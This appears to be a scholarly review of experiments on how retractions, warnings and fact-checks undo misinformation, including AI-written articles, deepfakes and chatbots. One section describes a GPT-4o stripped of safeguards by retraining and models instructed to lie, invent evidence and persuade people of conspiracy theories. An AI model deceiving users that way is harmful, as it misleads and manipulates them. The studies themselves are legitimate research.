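In the second experiment, with 68 students, retractions did not lower average reliance on the misinformation. Reliance averaged 4.9 with no retraction, 5.2 after one from a trustworthy source and 5.9 after one from an untrustworthy source, so the effect of trustworthiness seen in the first experiment did not clearly reappear. Even the 23 students who gave a trustworthy retraction the highest possible credibility rating averaged 4.8, far above the 3.1 among students who never saw the misinformation.

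It is hard to see how a reader could be justified in almost completely ignoring a retraction they consider fully credible. But the scale ran only from 0 to 3, so a reader could give the top rating and still have some doubt. Ecker and Antonio also suspect that rating every message while reading made the students unusually skeptical, and that this weakened the retractions most.

Students in both experiments found the original claims more believable than the retractions. Participants in *Vaccination against misinformation* did too when the retracting source was only an expert or only trustworthy, but not when it was both. A Bayesian reasoner would do something similar, because a message is less credible when it contradicts what one already thinks is likely. But in that study, belief in the misinformation predicted people's inferences, and belief in the retraction mattered only by lowering belief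 in the misinformation.

Some well-known findings can't distinguish between the accounts. Evidence of arson may have stopped Johnson and Seifert's students from blaming the paint by filling a gap in the story. But a Bayesian would also have suspected the paint less, because once arson explains the fire, the fire is no longer much evidence for another cause.

The evidence supports the rational account as a correction to researchers' usual standard, since people may have good reason not to return to the baseline of those who never saw the claim. The account is weaker as a description of how people think. It correctly predicts the direction of most credibility effects, but few individuals carry out the update, and people neglect information about a source when it comes too late. Measuring how much of the leftover belief is an error requires knowing the true values of a and b. Nobody knows these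 values for a news story, but an experimenter who draws balls from an urn can set them in advance.

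## Retractions whose information content is known

Experiments with ordinary stories cannot show whether continued influence is an error, because nobody knows how much the retractions should change people's beliefs. An experimenter can avoid this problem by setting the rules that produce both the evidence and its retraction, and telling participants those rules.

### A box with one truth ball

Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2026), in *Retractions*, did this with colored balls. At the start of each round, a computer chooses a "truth ball," which is equally likely to be yellow or blue, and puts it in a box with two yellow and two blue "noise balls." Participants judge how likely the truth ball is to be yellow. They see the color of a ball drawn at random from the box, but not whether it is the truth ball or a noise ball. The computer then returns the ball to the box.

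Participants start each round with two draws. In each of the next two periods, they see either a new draw or a check, with equal probability. For a check, the computer picks one of the round's earlier draws at random and reveals whether it was the truth ball. If it was, participants know the answer and the round ends. If it was noise, the check is a retraction. Participants play 32 rounds and report a probability after every draw or check. More accurate reports improve their chance of earning the higher of two payments.

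The box's contents determine what a Bayesian should believe. If the truth ball is yellow, three of the five balls are yellow, and if it is blue, only two are. A yellow draw therefore has a likelihood ratio of (3/5)/(2/5) = 3/2. If the odds were even beforehand, a yellow draw raises the probability that the truth ball is yellow to 60 percent.

Suppose the computer reveals that the yellow ball was noise. The chance of drawing a yellow noise ball is 2/5 whatever color the truth ball is, so the likelihood ratio of the draw and its retraction together is 1. The probability that the truth ball is yellow goes back to 50 percent. A new blue draw would have had the same effect, because its likelihood ratio is 2/3 and 3/2 × 2/3 = 1. This is the b = 0 case of the source-reliability model, because the computer never retracts a draw of the truth ball.

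The computer picks the draw to check at random, and this affects how far a retraction should lower belief. After two yellow draws, a Bayesian should be 69 percent confident that the truth ball is yellow, and a random check that exposes the second ball as noise should lower that to 60. If the computer instead always exposed a noise ball whenever there was one, the same retraction should lower it only to 67, because leaving the first ball unexposed would be some evidence that it was the truth ball. An observer who overlooked this would mistake correct reasoning for continued influence. Real fact-checkers choose what to check, so the same problem can arise outside the laboratory.

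### Retractions removed about half the effect

The main experiment had 366 participants, 211 recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2020 and 155 through Prolific in 2024. Including the variants, Gonçalves and colleagues tested 1,212 people. They compared beliefs after a retraction with beliefs in rounds where participants had never seen the retracted ball, and with beliefs after an equivalent new draw. A Bayesian's beliefs would not differ in either comparison.

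Retractions moved beliefs too little in both comparisons. After a retraction, beliefs were still 3.2 percentage points on average from where they would have been without the retracted ball, and they had moved 3.7 points less than after an equivalent new draw. New draws moved beliefs by 7.4 points on average, so retractions had about half the effect they should have had. The reversal fraction was 1 − 3.2/7.4 ≈ 0.57.

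The researchers also measured beliefs in log odds, because every draw should move log odds by the same amount. On a scale where that amount is 1, new draws moved beliefs by 1.08, while retractions fell short by 0.59 in the first comparison and 0.60 in the second. The reversal fraction is therefore about 0.46. Both figures are approximate because they compare an average shortfall with the average effect of a draw.

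An earlier draft, *Learning versus Unlearning* (2021), estimated that people update their beliefs about one third less from retractions than from new information. In the published analysis, the effects are almost identical for the 2020 and 2024 participants, so the larger published figure probably comes from a change in the analysis rather than the added participants.

The results behind the average vary a lot. The table shows the average reported probability, in percent, that the truth ball was yellow, using results from the same experiment that Gonçalves and colleagues reported in the appendix to a 2024 draft. Bayes' rule gives 40 percent for every entry in the last three columns.

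| Draws, then retraction | Before the retraction | After the retraction | After an equivalent new draw instead | Without the retracted ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, blue, then yellow retracted | 51.8 | 47.0 | 43.1 | 42.9 |
| Blue, yellow, then yellow retracted | 50.1 | 43.0 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Blue, blue, then one blue retracted | 35.4 | 38.8 | 41.0 | 42.9 |

The reversal fractions are 0.54, 0.99 and 0.45. In the second row, the retraction brought participants' beliefs back almost exactly to where a single blue ball would have left them. It still moved their beliefs less than another blue ball did, because they overreacted to the new ball. A retraction can therefore return beliefs to the never-exposed baseline and still change them less than new evidence does.

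With more draws, some retractions had very little effect. After two blue balls and a yellow one, retracting a blue ball should have brought participants' estimates to 50 percent. It raised the average only from 41.0 to 42.9, whereas a second yellow ball raised it to 48.0.

### Why confirmation bias cannot explain the shortfall

People also depart from Bayes' rule when they judge ordinary evidence, so the weak effect of retractions might result from a general bias. *Confirmation bias*, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that agrees with what one already believes, is an obvious candidate because accepting a retraction often means giving up a belief.

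Gonçalves and colleagues prove that a broad class of such biases can't account for their results. They call a participant *quasi-Bayesian* if the participant's report depends only on the correct probability and rises with it. Such a person might report 43 whenever Bayes' rule gives 40, and 57 whenever it gives 60. Bayes' rule gives 40 percent after a single blue ball, after yellow, blue and blue, and after yellow and blue with the yellow retracted. A quasi-Bayesian must therefore give the same answer in all three cases, but participants averaged 42.9, 43.1 and 47.0 respectively. A distortion could produce the last figure only by treating retractions differently from draws.

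The simplest version of this rule also fails for ordinary draws. Participants averaged 38.1 after blue, yellow and blue but 43.1 after yellow, blue and blue, although Bayes' rule gives 40 for both and neither includes a retraction, so the order of the balls evidently matters. The researchers' argument still works if the distortion depends on the earlier draws and their order, as long as they compare a retraction with a new draw after the same history. The comparison with people who never saw the ball is weaker in this respect because it sets three messages against one.

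Participants who have seen a yellow ball and then a blue one hold the same belief before the next message, whether it retracts the yellow ball or shows them another blue one. Both messages favor blue equally, so confirmation bias should affect the response to both in the same way. Yet the retraction moved participants 4.8 points and the new ball moved them 8.7. *Base-rate neglect*, the tendency to give too little weight to one's earlier belief, can't explain the difference either, because the earlier belief is the same in both cases.

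Confirmation bias also does not explain the shortfall, because retractions were underweighted most, relative to new draws, when they supported what participants already believed, and confirmation bias would produce the opposite. In a regression where Bayes' rule prescribes a weight of 1, participants gave new draws a weight of 1.56 when the draws agreed with their current belief and 0.91 otherwise, which is ordinary confirmation bias. The corresponding weights for retractions were 0.24 and 0.39.

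The design also removes several explanations that apply to news stories. Memory accounts don't fit easily, because all the draws stayed on the screen. The computer had no motive to lie, and participants had no political reason to prefer yellow. To test whether people find it hard to abandon evidence they have already acted on, one variant had 204 participants report a belief only at the end of each round, and the shortfall was about as large. Inattention doesn't explain it either, since the effect was slightly stronger among participants who answered every comprehension question correctly on the first try.

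### Are retractions harder to think about?

Gonçalves and colleagues propose that retractions are weak because they are more complex than direct evidence. A blue ball is by itself evidence that the truth ball is blue. Learning that the second draw was noise is evidence for neither color until one considers that draw's color, so using a retraction requires an extra step of reasoning.

In a causal diagram, the color of the drawn ball is a *collider*, a variable with two causes. Its causes are the color of the truth ball and whether the draw was noise. These are independent until someone sees the drawn ball, and then learning one gives information about the other.

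The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, but most people keep their first pick. The door the host opens depends on both the location of the prize and the contestant's pick, and people tend to ignore their own pick when they interpret the open door.

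In *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking*, Ellis and Spiegler (2026) formally model this kind of mistake, using people who draw inferences along only some of the links in a causal diagram. Someone who fails to connect the open door with their own pick sees no reason to switch. Ellis and Spiegler do not discuss retractions, but the same failure in the box experiment would leave belief where the draw had put it, with a reversal fraction of 0. Participants did much better on average, so they must take the extra step at least some of the time, or take it incompletely.

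Gonçalves and colleagues looked for signs that retractions were harder to process. Participants took 6 to 10 percent longer to respond to them, less than a second on an average response of about nine seconds. Their answers were 2.8 points further from the Bayesian answer than when they had never seen the ball, and 1.1 points further than after an equivalent new draw. The same person's answers to equivalent problems also varied more after a retraction. Participants barely noticed the difficulty; their confidence fell by only about 2 points out of 100.

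The delay and the variability are more informative than the accuracy result, which mostly repeats the main finding, because anyone who underreacts to retractions will give less accurate answers after them, whatever the reason. The delay was just as large in the second half of the experiment, when almost everyone had already seen a retraction, so the novelty of retractions is unlikely to explain it.

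The age of the retracted draw provides a stronger test because the computer chose it at random. Participants could return to their previous answer when the retraction concerned the latest ball, but an older ball required them to work out a new belief from a set of draws they had never considered by itself. Retractions of the latest ball moved beliefs 35 to 40 percent less than equivalent new draws did, compared with 50 to 55 percent less for retractions overall. Participants also responded faster and more consistently to retractions of the latest ball. The first two rows of the table show the same pattern, with a reversal fraction of 0.54 for the older yellow ball and 0.99 for the latest one.

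Two of the variants fit the complexity account less well. In one, 150 participants saw a single ball and then either its retraction or another ball. After a retraction, they only had to return to 50 percent, yet the shortfall was about as large as in the main experiment. The researchers caution against comparing the two experiments directly, because the effect depends on which balls people have seen. Still, if complexity causes the shortfall, it should be smaller in such an easy task.

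In the other variant, 164 participants saw a reminder with each retraction that a noise ball contains no information about the truth ball and that they should ignore it. This did not significantly improve their answers. If people fail because they don't work out what a retraction means, telling them should have helped more. They might still have struggled to calculate what they would have believed without the ball, though this is trivial in the one-ball version.

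The complexity account is therefore plausible but incomplete. The experiment shows that people treat retractions differently from equivalent evidence, but its evidence for why they do so is much weaker.

### When the first reaction predicts the last one

*Belief Updating with Misinformation* (Wittrock, Strobel and Tsakas, 2023) reports a similar experiment that found no continued influence on average. A computer chose either an urn with three red balls and one blue or an urn with three blue and one red, then mixed those four balls with six uninformative ones, three of each color. A red ball therefore had a likelihood ratio of 3/2, the same as a draw in the other experiment, and should have raised belief in the mostly red urn from 50 to 60 percent.

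The 540 participants each saw nine draws. After three of these, they learned whether the ball they had just seen was informative. If it wasn't, a Bayesian would return to the belief they had held just before the draw. Participants did so in 32 percent of the 985 retractions. In 34 percent they remained partly influenced by the retracted ball, and in another 34 percent they overcorrected past their earlier belief. These errors nearly cancelled out, with an average error of 0.9 points in the direction of the retracted ball, which was not significantly different from zero.

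Participants' reaction to the ball predicted which error they would make. For every point by which they overreacted to the ball, they ended about 0.61 points too high after its retraction. Suppose someone at 50 percent sees a red ball and should move to 60 percent under Bayes' rule. If they jump to 80, they end up at about 62 after the retraction. If they move only to 52, they end up at about 45. People who reacted correctly to the ball returned, on average, to their earlier belief.

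This suggests that people partly treat a retraction as a fixed amount of opposing evidence. The slope was 0.61. It would be 1 if people always subtracted the 10 points that a ball is worth, however many they had added, and 0 if they returned to their earlier belief. On this account, the influence that remains after a retraction depends as much on how strongly people believed the misinformation as on how well they understood the correction.

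Careless answers could create some of the same pattern. Suppose someone who believes 60 percent reports 50 by mistake, then reports 70 after a red ball and 60 after its retraction. They appear to have overreacted to the ball and then failed to discard it fully, but their only mistake was the first report. When Wittrock and colleagues controlled for errors in the earlier report, the slope stayed at about 0.64. Their control accounts for such mistakes only roughly, so carelessness may explain part of the relationship but probably not all of it.

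In both studies, people responded more strongly to a new ball that pointed the opposite way than to a retraction. The results differ on whether retractions return people's beliefs to where they would have been without the retracted ball. The difference is unlikely to be chance, because the second study estimates the average error precisely enough to rule out a leftover effect of 3.2 points.

One likely reason is that Wittrock and colleagues only retracted the latest ball, which is the easier case. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a shortfall also appeared in the one-ball version of the other experiment. Overreaction to the first evidence doesn't explain it either. In the box experiment, a single ball moved participants by about 7 points, less than the 10 that Bayes' rule prescribes, so going by the pattern in the urn study, they should have overcorrected after a retraction.

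The urn study also provides mixed evidence on whether retractions are harder to process. Participants took no longer to respond to retractions than to ordinary draws. But they underreacted when they learned that a ball had been informative, even if they had responded correctly to the ball itself. People may have trouble with any information about earlier information, not only retractions.

In a second experiment, 213 people learned whether each checked ball was informative as they saw it. The average error after an uninformative ball was no smaller than after a retraction, but fewer people gave wrong answers and their beliefs stayed closer together. The variance of people's beliefs was about 60 percent larger after three retractions in a row than after three balls labeled uninformative when shown. The average error can therefore be near zero even when corrections leave many people's beliefs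 too high or too low.

### What colored balls leave out

Both experiments measure stated belief, and participants never have to explain an event. Retracting a ball leaves no gap in a story, and the ball doesn't prompt people to think of a mechanism or recall an experience that might later support the belief. The retraction usually arrives within a minute, and nobody doubts it.

The effects are also small in absolute terms. A single ball is weak evidence, so even a retraction that did nothing would leave people who started at 50 percent only 10 points from the right answer. Neither experiment shows whether people would also keep half the effect of a claim that had moved them from 10 percent to 90.

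Wittrock and colleagues expect the errors to be larger in real settings, where political loyalties and other motives would add to them. This is plausible for some topics, but the errors could also be smaller than those with balls, because an abstract task can create difficulties that a familiar one lacks. The jurors in Kassin and Sommers's mock trial, for example, had little trouble disregarding an inaudible wiretap. Such a tape is much like a noise ball, since it provides no evidence about guilt, but most people can see why they should ignore it without thinking about probabilities.

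## What corrections achieve after AI-made misinformation

The experiments with colored balls define exactly what a retraction means. People who read a chatbot's article, watch a faked video or talk to a persuasive AI get vaguer signals, such as a line of small print, a warning label, a fact-check or a second conversation. The results seem to conflict, largely because the researchers asked different questions and compared different groups. A disclaimer like those chatbots display had no effect, while a corrective conversation reduced belief in a conspiracy theory to below its initial level.

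### An article by ChatGPT

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total. For the first, the researchers had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. They told some participants that ChatGPT had written the article and others that a person named Alex Kennedy had. A control group instead read about a radio host's retirement. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with seven statements, including one that these tax cuts would benefit all of society.

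The article raised agreement with its conclusions whichever of the two authors it named, with no significant difference between them. One group also read the line that ChatGPT displays, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", which made no detectable difference. Another group first read a passage explaining why AI-generated text can be biased or false. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but they still agreed with the article's conclusions about as much as people who had not read the passage.

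The second experiment used an article with seven arguments that ChatGPT had filled with invented experts, statistics and quotations. Some participants first read a longer warning about AI, which mentioned fake evidence of this kind. Others read a 77-word debunking after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and that the evidence was largely incorrect, and it listed common criticisms of trickle-down economics. Another group received both the warning and the debunking.

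Spearing and colleagues plot the group averages without listing them, but their test statistics can be used to estimate how much of the article's effect each message reversed. When groups are about the same size, the difference between two averages is proportional to the square root of F, the statistic for comparing them. F was 37.51 for uncorrected readers against the control group and 6.98 for uncorrected readers against those who received the debunking. Debunking therefore removed about √6.98/√37.51 ≈ 0.43 of the article's effect. The table gives the same calculation for the other messages. The warnings came before the article, so their figures are the share of the effect they prevented.

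| Message | Share of the article's effect removed or prevented |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1: disclaimer after the article | 0.10 |
| Experiment 1: warning about AI before the article | 0.11 |
| Experiment 2: longer warning about AI before the article | 0.30 |
| Experiment 2: debunking after the article | 0.43 |
| Experiment 2: longer warning and debunking | 0.76 |

The first three figures are not statistically distinguishable from zero. An estimated quarter or so of the article's effect remained after the combination, but the true remainder could be anything from nothing to slightly more than half. Spearing and colleagues' conclusion that the combination eliminated the article's influence entirely is therefore too strong. They base it on the lack of a significant difference between that group and the control group, but their Bayesian test favored "no difference" over "some difference" by only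 about two to one.

Even 0.76 may overstate how well the debunking worked. The debunking included criticisms of trickle-down economics that would probably have lowered agreement even among people who had never seen the article. The control group did not read those criticisms. A fairer baseline would be people who read only the criticisms. If they agreed less than the control group did, the debunking left more of the article's influence in place than the table implies.

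People can trust AI less and still rely on what it wrote, because an argument can be persuasive regardless of its source. A reader who finds it plausible that companies hire more when they pay less tax will find it just as plausible coming from a chatbot. Spearing and colleagues suspect that their participants did not know enough economics to spot the flaws themselves, so a general warning made them suspicious without giving them anything specific to reject. The debunking told them what was wrong. This would explain why the warning and debunking worked better together, although the combination beat debunking alone only narrowly (p = .047).

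### Videos that viewers know are fake

A *deepfake* is a realistic AI-made video that appears to show someone saying or doing something they never did. The European Union's AI Act requires people who make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, on the assumption that viewers can then disregard it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this assumption in three experiments.

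The first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, used a one-minute video in which someone secretly films an invented local official, John Carter, in a bar as he seems to admit to taking a bribe. The control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a video of an invented vegan influencer who confesses that someone saw her eating meat. Viewers rated guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 labeled "impossible to say."

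| Group | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: confession inaudible | −0.40 | −0.29 | – |
| Real video, no warning | – | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| Deepfake, no warning | – | 2.14 | – |
| Deepfake, general reminder that deepfakes exist | – | 0.73 | – |
| Deepfake, warning that this video is one | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Deepfake, warned and thought it was fake | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

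In the second experiment, the specific warning prevented roughly 63 percent of the video's effect, or (2.14 − 0.62)/(2.14 + 0.29), but the estimate is rough because the warned group had only 34 people. It measures prevention rather than reversal, because the warning came before the video and viewers could discount the confession as they heard it. None of the three experiments tested what happens when viewers learn afterward that a video was fake. The third had no control group, so it can show that the warning reduced the video's influence but not how much remained.

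The last row of the table is the most surprising, because these viewers said the video was a deepfake yet still leaned, on average, toward thinking the person guilty. Some of this may be reasonable. The group seems to include people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was fake, and someone who doubts a warning should keep some of the suspicion. Suppose a viewer thinks there is an 80 percent chance the video is fake, and would otherwise think there is a 20 percent chance Carter is guilty. If a real confession would settle the matter, the viewer should now put the chance of guilt at 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1 = 36 percent. But such doubt does not easily explain why 28 of the 52 believers in the first experiment concluded that Carter was guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

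Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out another explanation, based on how they framed the task. Carter does not exist, so participants were judging a fictional man on the basis of a video that was fake within the fiction. Some may have responded as people normally do to a film, accepting that a character who confesses to a murder committed it, although they know that an actor is reading lines. Participants' written explanations showed no sign of such confusion, but the researchers did not ask them directly how they understood the scenario.

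Warnings also made people doubt genuine evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely labeled the real video of Carter a deepfake, the average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without a warning. The general reminder also lowered guilt ratings for both the real and the fake video, but it did not make viewers noticeably more likely to think either was fake.

### A faked witness

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a witness's accusation instead of a confession and tested much larger groups. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in Britain read about an invented hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake podcast interview in which a woman says she saw a local politician, Christian Whittaker, behind the wheel. The control group read the same account but saw no video. Some viewers first read a warning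 that someone had flagged the video as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false.

The warning reduced belief in Whittaker's guilt in both experiments, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than the control group did. In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Viewers who saw the warning and heard about the convictions were influenced about half as much as unwarned viewers who heard that she was a doctor. Judging by the reported test statistics, they still rated Whittaker's guilt about one standard deviation higher than the control group did, a large difference.

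The warning made less difference when the witness already seemed unreliable. We would expect this from the small Bayesian model, because a discredited witness's accusation has less influence left to remove. In the first experiment, the researchers tried to vary credibility through the witness's accent, expecting British viewers to trust an Indian accent less, but viewers found the Indian-accented version more reliable and less likely to be fake. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people notice flaws in an artificial voice more easily when they know the accent well.

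The misinformation still had a large effect after the retraction, unlike in the experiments about John and his alleged affair, where retractions often worked fully. Spearing and colleagues suggest this is because a retraction leaves a gap in a story. Readers who formed an impression of John had many other facts about him and no event to explain. Viewers of the hit-and-run story had to explain who drove the car, and they had no suspect other than Whittaker. Naming a different driver would test this explanation, but neither experiment did so. The wording may also have contributed, because "likely to be false" gives viewers a reason to remain somewhat suspicious of Whittaker.

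### When the fact-check works but the reputation does not recover

Michael Hameleers and three colleagues studied deepfakes of real politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). They surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over about a week in 2021, according to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026). The American deepfake made the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathize with the people who had stormed the US Capitol. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an extreme speech against immigration.

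Most viewers were not fooled by the deepfakes, which they rated far less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinion of the politicians still fell, especially among the politicians' own supporters. A point-by-point fact-check shown right after the video made people believe it even less but did not repair the damage to the politician's reputation. Advice on how to spot false news, which some participants read beforehand, had almost no effect.

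This resembles Thorson's belief echoes, in which discredited information about a politician continues to shape attitudes. There may also have been little false belief for the fact-check to correct. If viewers already doubted the video and thought less of Pelosi anyway, their reaction probably did not depend much on believing that she had said those words, so further evidence that she hadn't would do little to change it. The result is harder to reconcile with the fact-checks of the 2020 election, where real misinformation hardly changed feelings toward politicians in the first place. Those false claims mostly fitted ordinary political conflict, whereas these videos showed politicians saying the opposite of what they were known for.

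In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation, and a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced or eliminated the damage. Correcting the facts may have helped more here than with the extreme speeches because a scandal depends on whether something happened, which a fact-check can settle. However, the two sets of experiments also differed in many other ways.

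Wrong labels can also change how people judge a video without changing how they judge its subject. In a two-wave experiment with 788 people, Franziska Marquart of the University of Copenhagen tested the effect of accusing an authentic video of being misinformation or disinformation. The accusation lowered the video's credibility for three days, even when it came after a delay, but did not change people's preferences about the policy in the video.

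### A chatbot that argues for a conspiracy theory

Unlike an article or video, a conversation can answer each person's questions and objections. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested whether this makes AI equally good at misleading and correcting people. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75 and randomly assigned them to discuss the theory with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against it.

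Study 1 used a version of the model that FAR.AI, the research organization of three co-authors, had retrained to remove its safeguards. Study 2 used the standard version, which argued for conspiracy theories just as readily. In both studies, the instructions allowed the model to lie and invent evidence.

Every participant whose belief the chatbot had tried to strengthen then received a correction. They read a screen explaining that the AI might have misled them and answered questions to check that they understood this. Next, they talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut every false claim in it with specific facts. Afterward, they rated the theory a third time.

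| Change from the starting belief, in points | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After the chatbot argued for the theory | +13.7 | +11.9 |
| The same people after the corrective conversation | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Different people, after the chatbot argued only against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |

Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the effect of the misleading conversation. Measured against people's own earlier belief, this is right. The correction removed 19.5 points in Study 1 after a rise of 13.7, a reversal fraction of about 1.4, and the corresponding figure in Study 2 is about 1.3. (The paper separately reports drops of 17.7 and 14.6 points, probably from a different statistical model, which would make both fractions slightly lower.)

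But people's earlier belief is a doubtful baseline here, for the same reason as in the bakery example. The corrective conversation withdrew the first chatbot's claims and also gave people facts against the theory, which should have lowered belief even among people who hadn't been misled. The last row of the table shows how far belief fell among people who heard only the case against the theory. Compared with theirs, the belief of participants who were misled and then corrected ended up 6.3 points higher in Study 1 and 9.7 points higher in Study 2. Given the uncertainty the paper reports, the first gap is probably between 4 and 9 points and the second between 7 and 13, so chance is unlikely to explain either.

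With the debunked-only group as the baseline, the reversal fraction falls from 1.4 to (13.7 + 5.8)/(13.7 + 12.1) ≈ 0.76 in Study 1 and from 1.3 to (11.9 + 3.2)/(11.9 + 12.9) ≈ 0.61 in Study 2. Whether the same correction appears to be an overcorrection or to leave ordinary continued influence therefore depends on the baseline.

There are good reasons to suspect that some influence remained. Much of what the first chatbot said was accurate. An automated fact-checker rated its claims 70 out of 100 for accuracy on average in Study 1 and 77 in Study 2. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 13.4 points in Study 1 and 9.7 in Study 2. The model could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and omitting their context, and a correction that rebuts false claims one by one may not address those facts. The participants had also spent a conversation working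 out why the theory might be true, much like the students who explained why risk-takers make good firefighters.

Still, the gap does not prove residual influence, because the debunking and corrective conversations were different treatments:

- The debunking chatbot had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, and permission to invent evidence. The corrective chatbot had instructions to set the record straight with verifiable facts, so it may simply have been less persuasive.
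- The debunking chatbot argued against the whole theory, while the corrective one concentrated on what the first chatbot had said.
- People could end the corrective conversation after a single message, and it came late in a study that took more than 20 minutes.
- The corrected participants had just learned that an AI had misled them, which is a sensible reason to give less weight to the next one.

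Other differences could have hidden some of the influence. The corrected participants knew that the researchers considered the first conversation misleading, and may have lowered their ratings to show that they had understood. If so, the real gap is larger than the table shows.

A cleaner test would first give people either a misleading conversation or an unrelated one, then give everyone the same debunking conversation. Any remaining difference in belief would then come from the misleading conversation. Part of that difference might still be justified, because someone who has learned a true fact that favors the theory has some reason to believe it a little more.

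Study 3 suggests that corrections can also work against claims that are true but misleading. The researchers told the standard model to use only accurate arguments. Its average accuracy score rose to 90, and it raised belief in the theories by only 4.8 points. In about 15 percent of cases, it did not follow the instruction to argue for the theory, and it often began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it. Belief fell considerably after the corrective conversation, although there were few false claims to correct. The second chatbot must therefore have done more than correct false claims, perhaps by supplying missing context or by arguing against the theory in general.

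After the correction, participants rated only the theory they had discussed. Trust in AI and belief in other conspiracy theories had both risen after the first conversation, but Costello and colleagues did not measure either again. In Study 1, trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale among people the chatbot misled, compared with 0.37 among those whose theory it debunked. Learning about the deception may have reversed this rise or even taken trust below its starting point, but a correction could also fix one belief and leave the person more open to the next false claim. The paper reports no later follow-up, so we don't know from this study whether the corrected beliefs stayed lower for even a day.

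### When the chatbot corrects itself

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) focused mainly on trust. In the study, 120 people chatted with a friendly bot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants rated how far they believed the claim and chatted some more. Then either Drew, an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a webpage corrected it.

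| Who corrected Drew's claim | Fall in belief | Trust in Drew afterward | Drew's perceived expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Sen and Lee conclude that the three corrections worked equally well but that only self-correction preserved Drew's credibility. Both conclusions are less secure than they sound. Judging from their test statistics, they analyzed about 102 people, or 34 per group, so one correction could have been better than another by most of a point on the study's seven-point scales without the difference reaching significance.

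The experiment also had no group that never heard the false claim, and nobody rated the claim before Drew made it, so a reversal fraction can't be calculated from the fall in belief. Sen and Lee chose common misconceptions, so some participants probably already believed that spinach is rich in iron. The fall of almost three points could have left part of Drew's influence in place or corrected a belief that Drew did not cause.

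The trust ratings have a similar problem, because participants gave them only at the end. Self-correction may have preserved their trust, as Sen and Lee believe, or raised it above its earlier level. Some comments suggest that outside corrections reduced trust. One participant felt that Drew had been "super friendly" to cover up a lie. Others thought more of Drew for admitting the mistake, and one took it as a sign that the bot learns and updates its sources. But the experimenters had fixed both the error and the correction in advance. The correction was no evidence that Drew had improved, so at least this participant trusted it for a mistaken reason.

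People who had told Drew more about themselves changed their belief more when Drew made the correction (r = .38), but not when Dr. Kerry or the webpage did. If this holds in larger samples, a chatbot that people feel close to would be well placed to correct its own errors. That closeness might also make the errors more convincing, but the experiment did not test this.

### Why the results differ

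Detailed corrections generally worked better than vague ones, but little of the evidence for this comes from random assignment. The 2025 article experiments come closest. In them, a disclaimer did nothing and a debunking removed less than half of the effect, but the two messages were tested in different experiments with different articles, and debunking did not work significantly better than the longer warning about AI. The corrective conversations in the conspiracy experiments were far more detailed, because the second chatbot could answer every claim in the transcript and respond to follow-up questions. No experiment has compared such a conversation with a short written correction of the same misleading chat, so it isn't clear how much the extra detail contributed.

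The differences in results seem to depend more on what researchers asked afterward. In most of these experiments, a message changed people's answers about its subject more than the conclusions they drew from that subject. The passage about AI's flaws lowered trust in AI, but not agreement with the article. Deepfake warnings convinced many viewers that the video was fake but only partly cleared the person in it, and the fact-checks of Pelosi and Buma lowered belief in the footage without helping the politicians. The conspiracy experiments asked about the same theory that the second chatbot had argued against, and a correction is most likely to show an effect on that kind of question. If Costello and colleagues had also asked whether participants trusted the agencies that the theory accused, the correction might have looked less complete.

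The conversations looked even better when compared with people's own starting belief, because they also supplied new evidence against the theory. A deepfake warning, by contrast, tells viewers to ignore the video but gives no evidence that Carter or Whittaker is innocent, so it can normally do no more than return viewers to the level of the control group.

Almost all of these results also come from the first few minutes after the correction, and it is hard to predict which way they would change over time. Corrected beliefs tend to return, but the damage to Pelosi's and Buma's reputations had largely faded within a week, even though the fact-checks did nothing to repair it. A researcher who measured their reputations only at the end of that week might have concluded that the fact-checks had worked.

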